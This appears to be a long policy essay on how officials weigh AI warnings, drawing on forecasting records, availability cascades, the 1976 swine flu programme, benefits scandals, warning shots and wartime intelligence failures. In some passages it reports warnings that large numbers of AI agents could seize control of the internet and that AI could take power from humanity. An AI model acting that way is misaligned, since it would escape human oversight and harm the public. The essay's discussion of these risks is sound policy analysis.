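At a conference in December 2024, Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, gave the most common form of the charge that AI warnings were overblown. He said safety advocates had a crying-wolf problem because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world" and people were starting to discount the predictions. At the same event, the investor Sarah Guo argued more broadly that people had once thought everything from trains to electricity would end the world.

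One safety advocate tested both claims and found little support for the historical one. Victorian doctors worried that rail travel drove passengers mad, and New Yorkers feared overhead electric wires after the wires had killed people, but the advocate could find no credible expert who had expected either technology to destroy humanity. In 2008 some laymen feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and swallow the Earth, but physicists reassured them. With AI, many of the field's leading experts are giving the warning themselves.

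In response to Roose's charge, the advocate asked on Twitter for any specific prediction of an AI catastrophe that had since proved wrong, and received none that qualified. This is weak evidence, since fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and most of the advocate's followers were sympathetic. The search did turn up lesser faults. One think tank had proposed strict rules for models above a computing threshold that released models had already passed, and a protest group appeared to have demanded the deletion of models that turned out to be harmless. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known pessimist, refuses to give dates, so his predictions cannot be proved wrong. The advocate conceded, as few others have in public, that the charge will be fair if AI able to take power from humanity has not arrived within ten years.

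The accusation also comes from people who dislike AI companies. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), written for the British campaign Pull the Plug, accuses insiders of exaggerating the danger of their products to advertise them. Jones lists mass job losses, loss of control and "unimaginable risks" that were supposedly imminent, and concludes that none of it has "come to pass". As evidence that such risks were said to be imminent, Jones cites a news report on the extinction statement of May 2023, but that statement gave no date. Jones also criticises Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills everyone at about 10 per cent over roughly ten years. It is too early in 2026 to call that estimate a failure. Jones makes a stronger point in complaining that journalists repeat such figures without asking how the speaker reached them.

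Katja Grace, who has run large surveys of AI researchers, wrote on her blog, worldspiritsockpuppet, in 2026 that people keep asking her whether safety advocates cried wolf over some early GPT model. She knows of nobody who did, but she thinks rushing to say so is a mistake because it concedes that a single unfulfilled warning would be shameful. If a wolf attack does a hundred times the damage of a needless alarm, up to 99 false alarms are worth raising to stop one attack. She adds that the boy in the fable was lying, whereas people now accuse anyone who openly worried about something that turned out well of crying wolf. She fears that researchers who see real dangers stay silent to avoid using up the movement's only chance.

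Grace's arithmetic is the cost-loss rule that forecasters use, and it is correct for the villagers. It is harder to apply to AI because the demands that come with the warnings range from publishing test results, which costs little, to halting the industry's main work for months. Ninety-nine needless pauses would be very expensive. Grace also recognizes that a forecaster who gives only low probabilities could go on indefinitely without being shown wrong. She proposes collecting many predictions from each person or movement and scoring them, which works only for those who make predictions that can be checked.

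Some warnings now include a date. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that large numbers of AI agents acting together might seize control of the internet within six to twelve months unless developers put more work into safeguards. That period ends by mid-September 2027, but the warning is tentative and conditional. If the year passes quietly after companies have strengthened their safeguards, the argument over Italy will start again, and it will be easier to settle if someone records now which companies did what.

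### The forecasts that were too low

People who complain of failed AI alarms seldom count the forecasts of slow progress that proved wrong, which misled the officials who relied on them just as much. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts in October 2026, including his own. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and not by much, since what they expected in six months tended to happen in six to eighteen.

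| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, who was more bullish than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above the average forecast) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
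| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics | About 2054 (median of more than 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026 |

Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few to foresee the progress in mathematics. Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy" and later complained of "scare, hype, release".

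Other checks mostly agree with Todd, though the size of the error varies by period. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports a January guess that, by the end of the year, AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a human expert about 24 hours. By early March, the estimate for the newest model was already about 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found smaller errors in a survey covering only 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent and the result was 40.7, but forecasts for a test of hacking skill were 20 points too low. The larger misses in Todd's list come mainly from 2026, when progress sped up.

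Todd's scores weaken the popular argument that AI warnings can be discounted because the people giving them always exaggerate how fast the technology is moving. On the whole, the calmer forecasters were less accurate. The scores do not test warnings of harm, since a model can pass a mathematics test years early without anyone losing control of it. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. An official therefore needs separate records of what each source said AI would be able to do and what it said would happen as a result. Most of those now warning governments about extreme harms have a long record of predicting capabilities but a very short one of predicting consequences.

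## How disasters and policy failures change officials' readiness to act

Officials who distrust forecasts may still act quickly on harm they have seen. After a disaster or a visible policy failure, they are often more willing to believe the next warning of the same kind and to pay for precautions. They can also give that warning too much weight, just as they can discount one that follows several false alarms.

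The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied this effect in *After Disaster* (1997). He called the episodes focusing events, meaning sudden, fairly rare and harmful events that strike a particular place or group and that the public and officials learn of at about the same time. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska. Congress had failed for more than a decade to agree on an oil spill law, but it passed one the following year.

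Birkland found that earthquakes led to more sustained policy work than hurricanes, largely because seismologists and engineers were organised to press for particular measures after each earthquake, while hurricanes had no comparable group. A disaster involving AI would have organised campaigners on several sides, and they would probably disagree about its cause.

### How alarm spreads

A disaster that few people witnessed can still frighten a whole country. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, explained this by combining availability, or ease of recall, with the ways people influence one another. They called the process an availability cascade. It usually runs as follows:

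1. An event or a striking claim gives people an example of a danger.
2. People who know little about the danger take other people's alarm as evidence.
3. People who have doubts keep quiet or pretend to agree, because they do not want to seem stupid or callous.
4. Activists, journalists and politicians publicise the example, sometimes for gain and often because they sincerely believe in the danger.
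5. As doubters fall silent, examples of the danger become easier to recall, so it seems likelier still.
6. Officials hear little else and fear blame, so they spend money or pass a law.

The second step can mislead people who reason well. For example, residents might have to judge a waste dump that is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. Each privately receives one clue, which is right two times in three. They announce their opinions in turn, tossing a coin if the evidence is evenly balanced. If the first two say the dump is dangerous, a third whose own clue points to safety should still put the chance of danger at about 56 per cent and agree with them. Everyone who speaks later should also agree, whatever their own clue. When the dump is in fact safe, there is a 22 per cent chance that the first two speakers will both call it dangerous. A minister might then hear from a thousand worried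 residents whose opinions provide no more evidence than the first two did.

Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, an abandoned waterway near Niagara Falls, New York. Between 1942 and 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company filled it with more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste, covered the waste with dirt and sold the land to the local board of education for a dollar. A school and more than 200 houses were then built in the area. The canal overflowed in 1976 after years of heavy rain, and tests detected low levels of carcinogens in nearby basements. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reported in early 1978 that the water was safe to drink.

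That June Lois Gibbs, a local housewife, read frightening stories in the newspaper and began going door to door. She became president of the homeowners' association and urged residents to report every symptom, even a few extra pimples. In August the state health commissioner declared an emergency and asked pregnant women and children under two to leave temporarily. The other residents asked why their health mattered less. The governor, who was in a close race for re-election, agreed to move 239 families, and President Carter declared an emergency too. Scientists signalled within days that the dangers were exaggerated, but anyone who questioned the evidence risked being accused of a cover-up.

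In May 1980 the New York Times reported a study that had found abnormal chromosomes in 11 of 36 Love Canal residents. Someone had leaked the study before other scientists could review it, and reviewers later rejected it as flawed. Residents held two EPA officials hostage, and within days President Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families. Later that year Congress passed the Superfund law on waste sites, which provided $1.6 billion over five years. By 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion to the program.

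Kuran and Sunstein thought most of this money would have saved more lives elsewhere. They found no proof that the site had ever posed a significant risk to anyone, while tobacco was killing about 400,000 Americans a year. They were relying on the health evidence available in 1999, and a later follow-up by state health researchers reported somewhat more premature births and birth defects than expected among residents' children, though the numbers were small. The EPA had begun drafting a law on waste dumps before the newspapers took up the story, but the cascade raised the problem's priority far above what the evidence supported.

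Cascades can also hide a real danger. People who expect ridicule for their worries say little, and others take their silence to mean there is nothing to worry about. Kuran and Sunstein gave global warming as a possible example, and thought campaigners could help by breaking such a silence. The 2023 extinction statement may have worked partly this way, because researchers who had kept their fears private could see that Hinton and Bengio shared them.

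Vivid dangers also make people neglect probability. Sunstein (2002) argued in *Probability Neglect* that people may worry too much about a frightening risk, or ignore a substantial one, because they give little thought to how likely it is. In an experiment reported by Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011) in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, people were willing to pay the same amount to remove a vividly described cancer risk from drinking water even when the risk was ten times larger. In another, people demanded the same payment to accept a painful but harmless electric shock whether its chance was 1 or 100 per cent. An official who reacted this way to AI would respond identically to a one-in-a-hundred danger and a one-in-ten danger, although a costly precaution might be worth taking only against the more likely one.

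### The swine flu programme of 1976

Officials can also give a warning too much weight when the public is calm. In January 1976 army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey, began to fall ill, and one who had refused to go to hospital died after an overnight hike. In February the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) found swine flu in four of the cases, including his. The virus was related to the one that experts blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans.

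*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), written at the request of Joseph Califano, a later health secretary, reconstructs what followed from files and interviews. Experts had reason for concern because the virus had evidently passed between people, nobody under 50 had built up immunity to it, and many specialists believed that a new type of flu virus always caused a pandemic and that pandemics came roughly every eleven years. But investigators found only one death, 13 sick men and up to 500 infected recruits, all at Fort Dix. They searched other army camps, the surrounding towns and foreign countries, and found no other spread between people.

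The danger grew as the warning travelled upwards, although the evidence did not change.

| March 1976 | Who described the danger | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | The CDC's advisers on vaccines | Most privately put the chance of a pandemic at between 2 and 20 per cent, but nobody gave a figure aloud |
| 13th | David Sencer, director of the CDC, in a memorandum | A "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu, with the 1918 death toll among the facts |
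| 15th | David Mathews, health secretary, in a note to the budget director | The virus was projected to kill a million Americans that year |
| 24th | President Ford, announcing the programme | A "very real possibility" of an epidemic |

Mathews had combined two separate questions, whether the virus would spread and whether it would be as deadly as in 1918. If each outcome had a 2 per cent chance, the chance of both would be one in 2,500. Memories of 1918 still made the worst case vivid. Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, had grown up hearing his father's stories of that year, and officials at Mathews's staff meeting began telling similar stories when they heard about the virus.

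One of the advisers, Russell Alexander, asked at what point the government should stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and store the vaccine instead, but nobody answered him. Sencer's staff had already rejected storage because air travellers could spread flu across the country in less than the two weeks a vaccine takes to work. Manufacturers needed to order eggs for growing the vaccine, so Sencer's memorandum asked for a single "go or no go" decision on both making the vaccine and giving it to 213 million people. One of Ford's aides recalled the memorandum as "a gun to our head", since somebody would have leaked it if Ford had refused.

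Ford wanted to hear from scientists himself, so on 24 March he asked a roomful of them for a show of hands, and every hand went up. He asked for objections and heard none, then offered to wait in the Oval Office for anyone who preferred to speak privately. One expert later regretted not having said that the country should first be sure the threat was real. A single objection might have mattered. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, which Kuran and Sunstein cite, people judging the length of lines gave plainly wrong answers about a third of the time when everyone else in the room did, and far less often when one other person disagreed with the group.

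Congress provided $135 million. After delays over legal liability and children's doses, vaccination began on 1 October. Within two weeks, three elderly people had died after receiving the vaccine at the same Pittsburgh clinic, and nine states suspended vaccination, although investigators found no link between the deaths and the vaccine. In November a doctor in Minnesota reported a patient with Guillain-Barré syndrome, an occasionally fatal paralysis, and other cases soon followed. The government suspended the programme on 16 December. More than 40 million civilians had received the vaccine, twice the previous record for a flu season. Only one person, in Missouri, had caught swine flu that autumn without a direct link to pigs.

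By January the CDC estimated that a vaccinated person had about a 1 in 105,000 chance of developing the syndrome, eleven times the usual risk, and a 1 in 2 million chance of dying from it. Across 40 million people, that comes to about 380 cases and 20 deaths.

Neustadt and Fineberg found no party politics in the decision. Their diagnosis had seven parts:

- specialists were too confident in theories that rested on little evidence;
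- the programme suited several people's existing personal agendas;
- health professionals were zealous to make their lay superiors do the right thing;
- officials committed themselves early to more than they had to decide;
- they did not treat uncertainty in a way that prepared them to reconsider;
- they asked too few questions about the science and about whether the plan would work in practice;
- they neglected the press and the long-term credibility of their institutions.

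The absence of a pandemic does not prove that Ford was wrong. Even a one-in-2,500 chance of a disease that would kill a million people amounts to 400 expected deaths, and a milder pandemic was much likelier. Vaccinating all 213 million Americans would have caused about 100 deaths from a side effect that nobody involved in the decision foresaw. The vaccine would not have saved everyone, but making it was a defensible precaution. The most damaging criticism is that officials had more than six months between the decision and the first injection, and could have used that time to settle what evidence would lead them to keep the vaccine in storage.

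Officials also remember what happened to the people in charge. CDC staff had predicted that they would be blamed for shortages if the pandemic came and for crying wolf if it did not. In late January 1977 Califano's department decided to replace Sencer, and the news broke on 7 February while he was presenting evidence at a public meeting. When another swine flu appeared in 2009, Government Executive's *Flu's Fine Line* (2009) asked whether officials would repeat the mistakes of 1976. *The Challenge of Providing the Public with Actionable Information during a Pandemic* (Gerwin, 2012) reports that press reports, government messages and public views of the new vaccine did not match, despite careful attention to that history. If Meyer is right that memories of 2009 slowed Europe's response to the coronavirus, the overreaction to swine flu made officials discount the coronavirus warning.

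### Regret over technology policy

Legislators have not experienced an AI disaster comparable to a pandemic, but they do remember earlier technologies that they think governments handled badly. In May 2023 Senator Richard Blumenthal told a Senate hearing on AI that Congress had "failed to meet the moment on social media" and had to act on AI before the risks became real. Two years later some Republicans proposed a ten-year halt to state AI laws. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who helped lead the opposition, argued that Congress should not stop states from regulating AI before it had passed a law to protect children online. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal.

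Opponents of early AI laws cite the internet policy of the 1990s as a precedent. In 1997 the Clinton administration declared that private companies should lead the development of internet commerce and that governments should avoid undue restrictions. Ted Cruz, chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, credited that approach with America's lead in technology at a committee hearing in May 2025 and warned against copying Europe.

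The two sides are largely remembering the same policy. In 1996 Congress also passed Section 230, which protects websites from most liability for what their users post. It helped American companies grow and is one reason critics later found them so hard to hold responsible. Cruz judges light regulation by the industry it produced, and Blumenthal by the harm to users. Both may be right about the past. Whether AI should have similar freedom depends on the kind of harm it may do. Legislators can regulate a social network after its harms become clear, though with difficulty, but they cannot recall a model once its weights have been available for anyone to download.

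European officials instead regret the burden of past regulation. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in 2018, and many businesses complain about its cost. In his September 2024 report on European competitiveness, Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, counted around 100 EU laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. He criticised both the GDPR and the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would postpone the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems and loosen some data-protection rules. According to *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026), Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, replied that the proposal would let loose unsafe AI systems.

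The regret has some basis. Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the data-protection law took effect, and that launches of new apps fell by half. But Google, Amazon and Facebook already dominated their markets before 2018, so the law can't explain why Europe had no equivalents. The law also applies to almost every organisation that holds personal data. A safety rule for the most powerful AI models would apply to a few very large companies, so a village sports club's cost of complying with the data-protection law is a poor guide to what such a rule would cost.

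Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues argue that officials are caught in an "analogy trap". They say the AI Act borrows from product-safety law and sorts systems mainly by how people use them, so regulators focus on particular products after developers have already chosen a model's design and abilities. They add that data-protection law gives individuals rights to information and redress but barely addresses how AI systems affect public debate as a whole. They concede that policymakers often learn successfully from existing frameworks, but they would treat some advanced AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, beside people, the state and companies. That proposal leaves officials with no earlier case of the same kind to consult.

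### What the benefits scandals taught

Two scandals in public administration are more specific precedents for AI, although neither depended on advanced technology. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay childcare benefits, often in full because of small errors. It chose which claims to check using a risk-scoring model that counted a lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

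Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, estimated a person's fortnightly earnings by dividing their yearly income from tax records by 26. Someone who was unemployed for six months and then earned A$26,000 in the next six appeared to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which they had properly received benefits. The government then demanded repayment and left people to prove that the estimate was wrong. The scheme unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people, and a royal commission condemned it in 2023.

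Officials who remember these cases know to ask whether a new automated system treats foreigners worse, whether a person checks its decisions and how somebody can appeal. The Netherlands gave its data-protection authority the job of coordinating supervision of algorithms, and the Australian commission recommended a legal framework for automated decisions. The EU's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, listed decisions on public benefits among its high-risk uses but set no specific duties for developers of general-purpose models. Legislators added those duties during the negotiations and settled them only after ChatGPT's release.

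The same questions are of little use for judging the laboratory's warning about water utilities. A model that helps criminals shut off a city's water may have no bias, and its victims have no decision to appeal. An official could go through the whole checklist and conclude that the model was safe. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens, and concern about unfair decisions could equally make an official more willing to listen to other warnings about AI.

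The scandals do contain a more general lesson about superiors ignoring warnings from their staff. In 2014, government lawyers in Australia advised that income averaging would be unlawful without new legislation. In 2017, a lawyer at the Dutch tax authority wrote that it had treated parents wrongly and should compensate them. Both organisations carried on for years. Officials who remember the ignored warnings, and not just that a computer was involved, have a precedent that applies directly to warnings from employees of AI companies.

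### When a disaster leads to an agreement

Many people who work on AI policy expect governments to act only after a "warning shot", a harmful but survivable incident that shows what more powerful AI could do. Other disasters suggest that such an incident might not be enough, at least to bring about an agreement between countries.

| Event | Conditions at the time | International result |
|---|---|---|
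| Three Mile Island, 1979 (a partial meltdown in Pennsylvania) | Very little radiation escaped, and none of the harm crossed a border | No treaty, though other countries improved training and emergency plans |
| Ozone hole, reported in 1985 | Countries had just signed a framework convention, and the UN had been preparing limits on the chemicals responsible | Montreal Protocol, 1987 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Fallout crossed Europe, and both Cold War blocs belonged to the International Atomic Energy Agency | Two binding conventions within five months |
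| Fukushima, 2011 | The same agency existed, but most of the harm was in Japan | A non-binding action plan |
| Covid-19, from 2020 | Harm was worldwide, but governments disputed the origin of the virus and competed for vaccines | A pandemic agreement in 2025, without the United States |

Chernobyl and Fukushima both received the highest rating on the international scale for nuclear accidents, so severity alone does not explain the results. Agreements followed most quickly where the harm crossed borders, nobody could seriously dispute its cause, governments' interests were compatible, a trusted body could bring them together, and experts had already prepared a remedy. The ozone case took much longer than the dates in the table suggest. Scientists identified the danger in 1974, and the chemical industry resisted regulation for about a decade before DuPont, the largest producer, came to support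 international limits.

We cannot tell from five famous cases which of these conditions is essential, and governments have made some agreements without a disaster, such as the 1959 treaty that keeps Antarctica free of military bases. But the conditions look unfavourable for AI. The leading countries are rivals, no international body combines technical expertise on AI with the authority to draft a treaty, and the cause of an AI incident may be hard to establish. After a power grid failure, for example, the developer and the operator could dispute whether the operator, the model or a hacker was responsible.

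After the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear companies set up a body to inspect one another's plants, and it became the model for a worldwide association of operators formed after Chernobyl. A small AI incident could similarly lead to an institution that governments would use after a larger incident.

### The case against waiting for a warning shot

An official who waits for a warning shot is assuming that one will come before any irreversible disaster, that governments will understand it, and that they will still have time to act. Suppose the chances of these are 70, 50 and 70 per cent, each given that the earlier assumptions hold. Waiting then has about a 25 per cent chance of working. These figures are invented, but the combined chance is always lower than the smallest figure unless the other two are certain.

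Governments could misread an AI incident in several ways. If criminals used AI to design a virus, investigators might never learn that AI had been involved, since they still disagree about where the coronavirus came from. A cyberattack might persuade ministers to buy more AI for defence, and a spectacular military success would probably persuade them to build more powerful systems. If incidents became gradually worse, people might get used to each one before the next and never be shocked. By then hospitals and banks might depend so heavily on a faulty system that officials would rather make a small repair than shut it down.

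Campaigners who call every minor incident a warning shot risk worsening their reputation for crying wolf, but those who save the term for a catastrophe may use it too late. Some reject the idea of warning shots altogether. They argue that AI differs from oil tankers and waste dumps because a single failure could kill everyone, including officials, who therefore have a personal reason to act in advance. They compare AI with nuclear weapons, whose power governments understood before the first explosion.

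That comparison supports only half of the argument. In 1940 the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls warned the British government that a bomb made from a few kilograms of uranium was possible and that Germany might build one. Officials took the warning seriously without a disaster to persuade them, and they responded by starting work on a bomb.

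## Whether precedents move officials or only supply arguments

When a warning about AI arrives, a minister who dislikes regulation can cite the year 2000 bug, and one who distrusts technology companies can cite social media. Many political scientists suspect that officials usually choose a position first, for reasons of party, interest or ideology, and then find a past episode that supports it. If so, teaching ministers better history would change little, because they would find another episode to cite.

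### Position first, precedent second

Mumford (2015), in *Parallels, prescience and the past*, makes this case for American and British policy after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Mumford adds a seventh task to Khong's six, supplying an ideological rationale. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, supporters compared talking to Saddam Hussein with appeasing Hitler at Munich, and opponents predicted another Vietnam, so each side's precedent matched the policy it wanted. By 2007 the comparison with Vietnam was damaging support for the war, but President George W. Bush used the same comparison to argue that leaving too early would embolden the enemy.

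Mumford shows convincingly that politicians use historical analogies to win support, but not that they do so more than they used to. He does not count analogies before and after 2001, and one of his examples is from 1956, when British prime minister Anthony Eden compared Egypt's leader with Hitler to win President Eisenhower's support over the Suez Canal. Much of his evidence also comes from speeches and newspaper articles, which were meant to persuade.

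Some advocates go further and rewrite the past. The essay in E-International Relations describes Americans who favoured military intervention and retold the Vietnam War as winnable to support lessons such as "staying the course". It suggests that lessons spread when they are simple, urge action and flatter the nation, and that accuracy has little to do with it. The survey that asked Americans whether Iraq was more like Vietnam or the Second World War also fits this account, since party predicted the answers better than age did. In 2009, history was central to both sides of the American debate on national security, according to Brands and Suri (2016) in *Thinking about History and Foreign Policy*.

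Levy (1994), in *Learning and foreign policy*, distinguishes learning from the strategic use of history, though the two can look alike in a speech. Leaders learn when experience, or their reading of it, changes what they believe or how firmly they believe it. They use history strategically when they cite it to persuade others but their own beliefs have not changed. A leader who draws a foolish lesson from Munich has still learned in this sense, and Levy considers incorrect learning an important source of policy change.

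Whether precedents move officials or only supply arguments affects how to help them judge AI warnings better. An accurate account of the year 2000 bug may help a minister who discounts a warning because she misremembers the bug. But if she discounts it because her party has promised not to burden technology companies, the account will only lead her to stop using the example.

Levy's list of leaders who invoked Munich includes Truman over Korea, Eden over Suez, Kennedy over the Soviet missiles in Cuba, Johnson over Vietnam and the elder Bush over Kuwait. They came from two countries and different parties, which suggests that a generation had absorbed the lesson. But all five were also defending firm action, for which Munich is the obvious precedent, so they may have cited it only to support their case.

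### What private records add

Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, replied that leaders use analogies to think as well as to justify policy. His main evidence is that officials argued from precedents in documents they did not expect the public to read. Ball and Bundy, for example, argued over the lessons of the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in classified memoranda, which could not win either of them votes. Khong also traced the limits Johnson set on the fighting to the memory of Korea, and a preference for war cannot explain those limits.

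Some of Mumford's own material supports Khong. At a meeting of the National Security Council on 12 September 2001, Bush was frustrated that everyone was thinking of the 1991 Gulf War, the wrong analogy in his view. He had Vietnam in mind and expected a long war. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, also kept thinking of Vietnam, because he saw no coherent plan. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, remembered its pauses in bombing and wanted none. That December, however, Bush told the public that the terrorists were heirs to fascism, so a historian who had only his speeches would have misidentified the precedent he used with his advisers.

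Speeches can also leave out a precedent that a leader has in mind. As prime minister, Tony Blair took care not to equate Saddam with Hitler. In his memoirs, which Mumford quotes, he later wrote that he had come to see a parallel with the rise of fascism. A memoir is weak evidence too, since its author is defending a record.

Private statements are not always sincere, because officials spend much of their time persuading one another. Eden, for example, compared Egypt's leader with Hitler in a letter to a fellow head of government. Jervis (1988) warns in *War and Misperception* that historians have to separate what leaders believed from what they wanted others to think they believed. He adds that some leaders may have no clear view at first and develop one to fit what they have already done. Such a leader could sincerely write a precedent in a diary weeks after making the decision it seems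 to explain. The elder Bush's letter to his children and his wartime diary, which Inboden uses, are better evidence than Eden's letter because Bush was not writing to anyone who could block his policy.

### Evidence that would separate the accounts

Four kinds of evidence can help to show whether a precedent shaped an official's judgement.

| Evidence | If the precedent shaped the judgement | If it only supplied an argument | Main weakness |
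|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | The official cites the episode, or changes course because of it, before taking a position | The episode first appears after the official has taken a position | Records seldom show when an idea occurred to someone |
| Private records | The same episode appears in diaries and closed meetings, with its drawbacks | It appears mainly in speeches and in letters to people whose support the official needs | Officials argue for their positions in private too |
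| Cost to the speaker | The official accepts a lesson that hurts their party, career or favoured policy | The official cites only lessons that help | Outsiders rarely know all of a person's interests |
| Randomised experiments | Officials who read about different episodes judge the same warning differently | Their judgements are the same whichever episode they read about | Samples are small and the cases are invented |

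It is hard to tell from senators' records whether precedents shaped their views on AI or only supplied arguments. Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn introduced a bill to protect children online in February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT appeared, so their regret about social media came before their positions on AI. Blackburn later cited the lack of such a law when she opposed a proposal from her own party to halt state AI laws, which put her at some political disadvantage. But the proposal might also have blocked a 2024 law in Tennessee, her state, that protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices. She may have learned from social media, defended her state's musicians, or both. Ted Cruz, who credits the light regulation of the 1990s with America's lead in technology, had opposed new internet rules for about a decade. His view of AI could come from that history, or from a general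 dislike of regulation that also shapes how he reads the history.

### Israel in 1973

Governments have received many more warnings of war than of AI disasters, and historians have had longer to study the records. In April 1973 an Egyptian informant told the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, that Egypt planned to attack in mid-May. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, thought war unlikely. David Elazar, the chief of staff, wanted to prepare anyway, and the government approved a costly alert that lasted until August without an attack.

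At the start of October, Egyptian and Syrian forces massed near Israel's lines again, and Zeira again thought war unlikely. Elazar put the standing army on its highest alert but did not press for a general call-up of reservists, who made up most of Israel's military strength. He pressed for one only on 6 October, after the informant warned overnight that the attack would come that day. It began at about two in the afternoon, with the call-up barely under way. More than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died in the war.

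In the usual telling, the false alarm in May made Israel's leaders slow to believe the warnings in October. Historians have several other explanations:

- Israeli intelligence officers held that Egypt would not fight until it had aircraft or missiles able to strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt.
- The easy victory of 1967 had left commanders confident that the standing army and the air force could hold off a first attack.
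- The prime minister, Golda Meir, and the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, feared that a call-up might provoke a war or lead Washington to blame Israel for one.
- Egypt had repeatedly called up its own reservists for exercises and sent them home, so another build-up looked routine.

Zeira held the theory about Egyptian aircraft before the spring and gave the same forecast both times, so the false alarm cannot have created his doubts, as the usual telling has it, though it probably hardened them. Elazar's case is more informative because his response changed. He overrode Zeira's estimate in the spring but largely accepted it in October until the last morning. He may have learned to distrust alarms, or he may have learned that Zeira had been right the last time the two disagreed. The second lesson is reasonable, but one disagreement is very little evidence about who is the better judge. The informant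 may not have been wrong in the spring, since some accounts hold that President Sadat of Egypt planned to attack in May and postponed it.

Dayan's conduct also shows that the false alarm had a limited effect, since he was still willing to take modest precautions. About a week after the predicted date had passed, he told the general staff to be ready for war in the second half of the summer, and in late September he sent more tanks to the Syrian front.

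A lower estimate of the chance of war cannot by itself explain why Israeli leaders hesitated to call up the reserves in October. Suppose the alarm in May had halved their estimate, from 20 to 10 per cent. By the cost-loss rule, a call-up would still have been worthwhile if a surprise attack would do more than ten times as much damage as a needless call-up, and it clearly would have. The leaders were also weighing other consequences, including American blame.

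Testimony from after the war does not settle whether the false alarm in May influenced officials or only gave them an argument. The official commission of inquiry, under the judge Shimon Agranat, heard witnesses in private, but their careers were at stake and the false alarm was a convenient excuse. The commission put much of the blame on military intelligence's attachment to its theory about Egypt. That theory would probably have caused most of the hesitation even without the false alarm. The alarm's main effect was to raise Zeira's standing just when his colleagues needed to question him.

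The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that the crucial mistakes before such surprises usually come from the leaders who receive intelligence, less often from analysts and seldom from the people who collect it. Israel in 1973 fits this only in part. Its collectors did well, but the worst error was an analyst's confident forecast, and the leaders erred by relying on it.

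### Warnings of a Russian invasion in 2022

From November 2021, American and British officials warned their allies that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine. Many French and German officials saw the same troop buildup but doubted that President Putin would order a full invasion. Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, was in Kyiv when the attack began on 24 February 2022 and had to leave by road.

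Commentators often trace these doubts to Iraq. In 2002 and 2003 the American and British governments said that Saddam Hussein had stocks of chemical and biological weapons. France and Germany opposed the invasion, and inspectors later found no such stocks. Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, acknowledged this history at the UN Security Council a week before Russia invaded Ukraine, when he said he had come "not to start a war, but to prevent one".

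If the memory of Iraq caused the doubts, governments should have differed in 2022 according to what they did in 2003.

| Country | Iraq in 2003 | Warnings in early 2022 | Another explanation for the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Joined the invasion | Helped to issue them | Shared much of the American intelligence |
| Poland | Joined the invasion | Largely believed them and offered Ukraine ammunition | A long history of Russian attacks |
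| Ukraine | Sent troops after the invasion | Played down the danger in public | President Zelensky wanted to prevent panic |
| France | Opposed the invasion | Doubted a full invasion | President Macron was still negotiating with Putin |
| Germany | Opposed the invasion | Doubted a full invasion | Dependence on Russian gas |

The pattern roughly fits, but the factor in the last column explains it at least as well. Ukraine had no grievance over Iraq and still played the danger down. Polish officials had their own precedent, Russia. Meyer, De Franco and Otto treat a warning of war as an attempt at persuasion, and on that view the recipient's trust in the source and the consequences of agreeing both matter. A German minister who accepted the warning would have had to reconsider a gas pipeline and years of diplomacy, while Polish ministers had opposed the pipeline all along.

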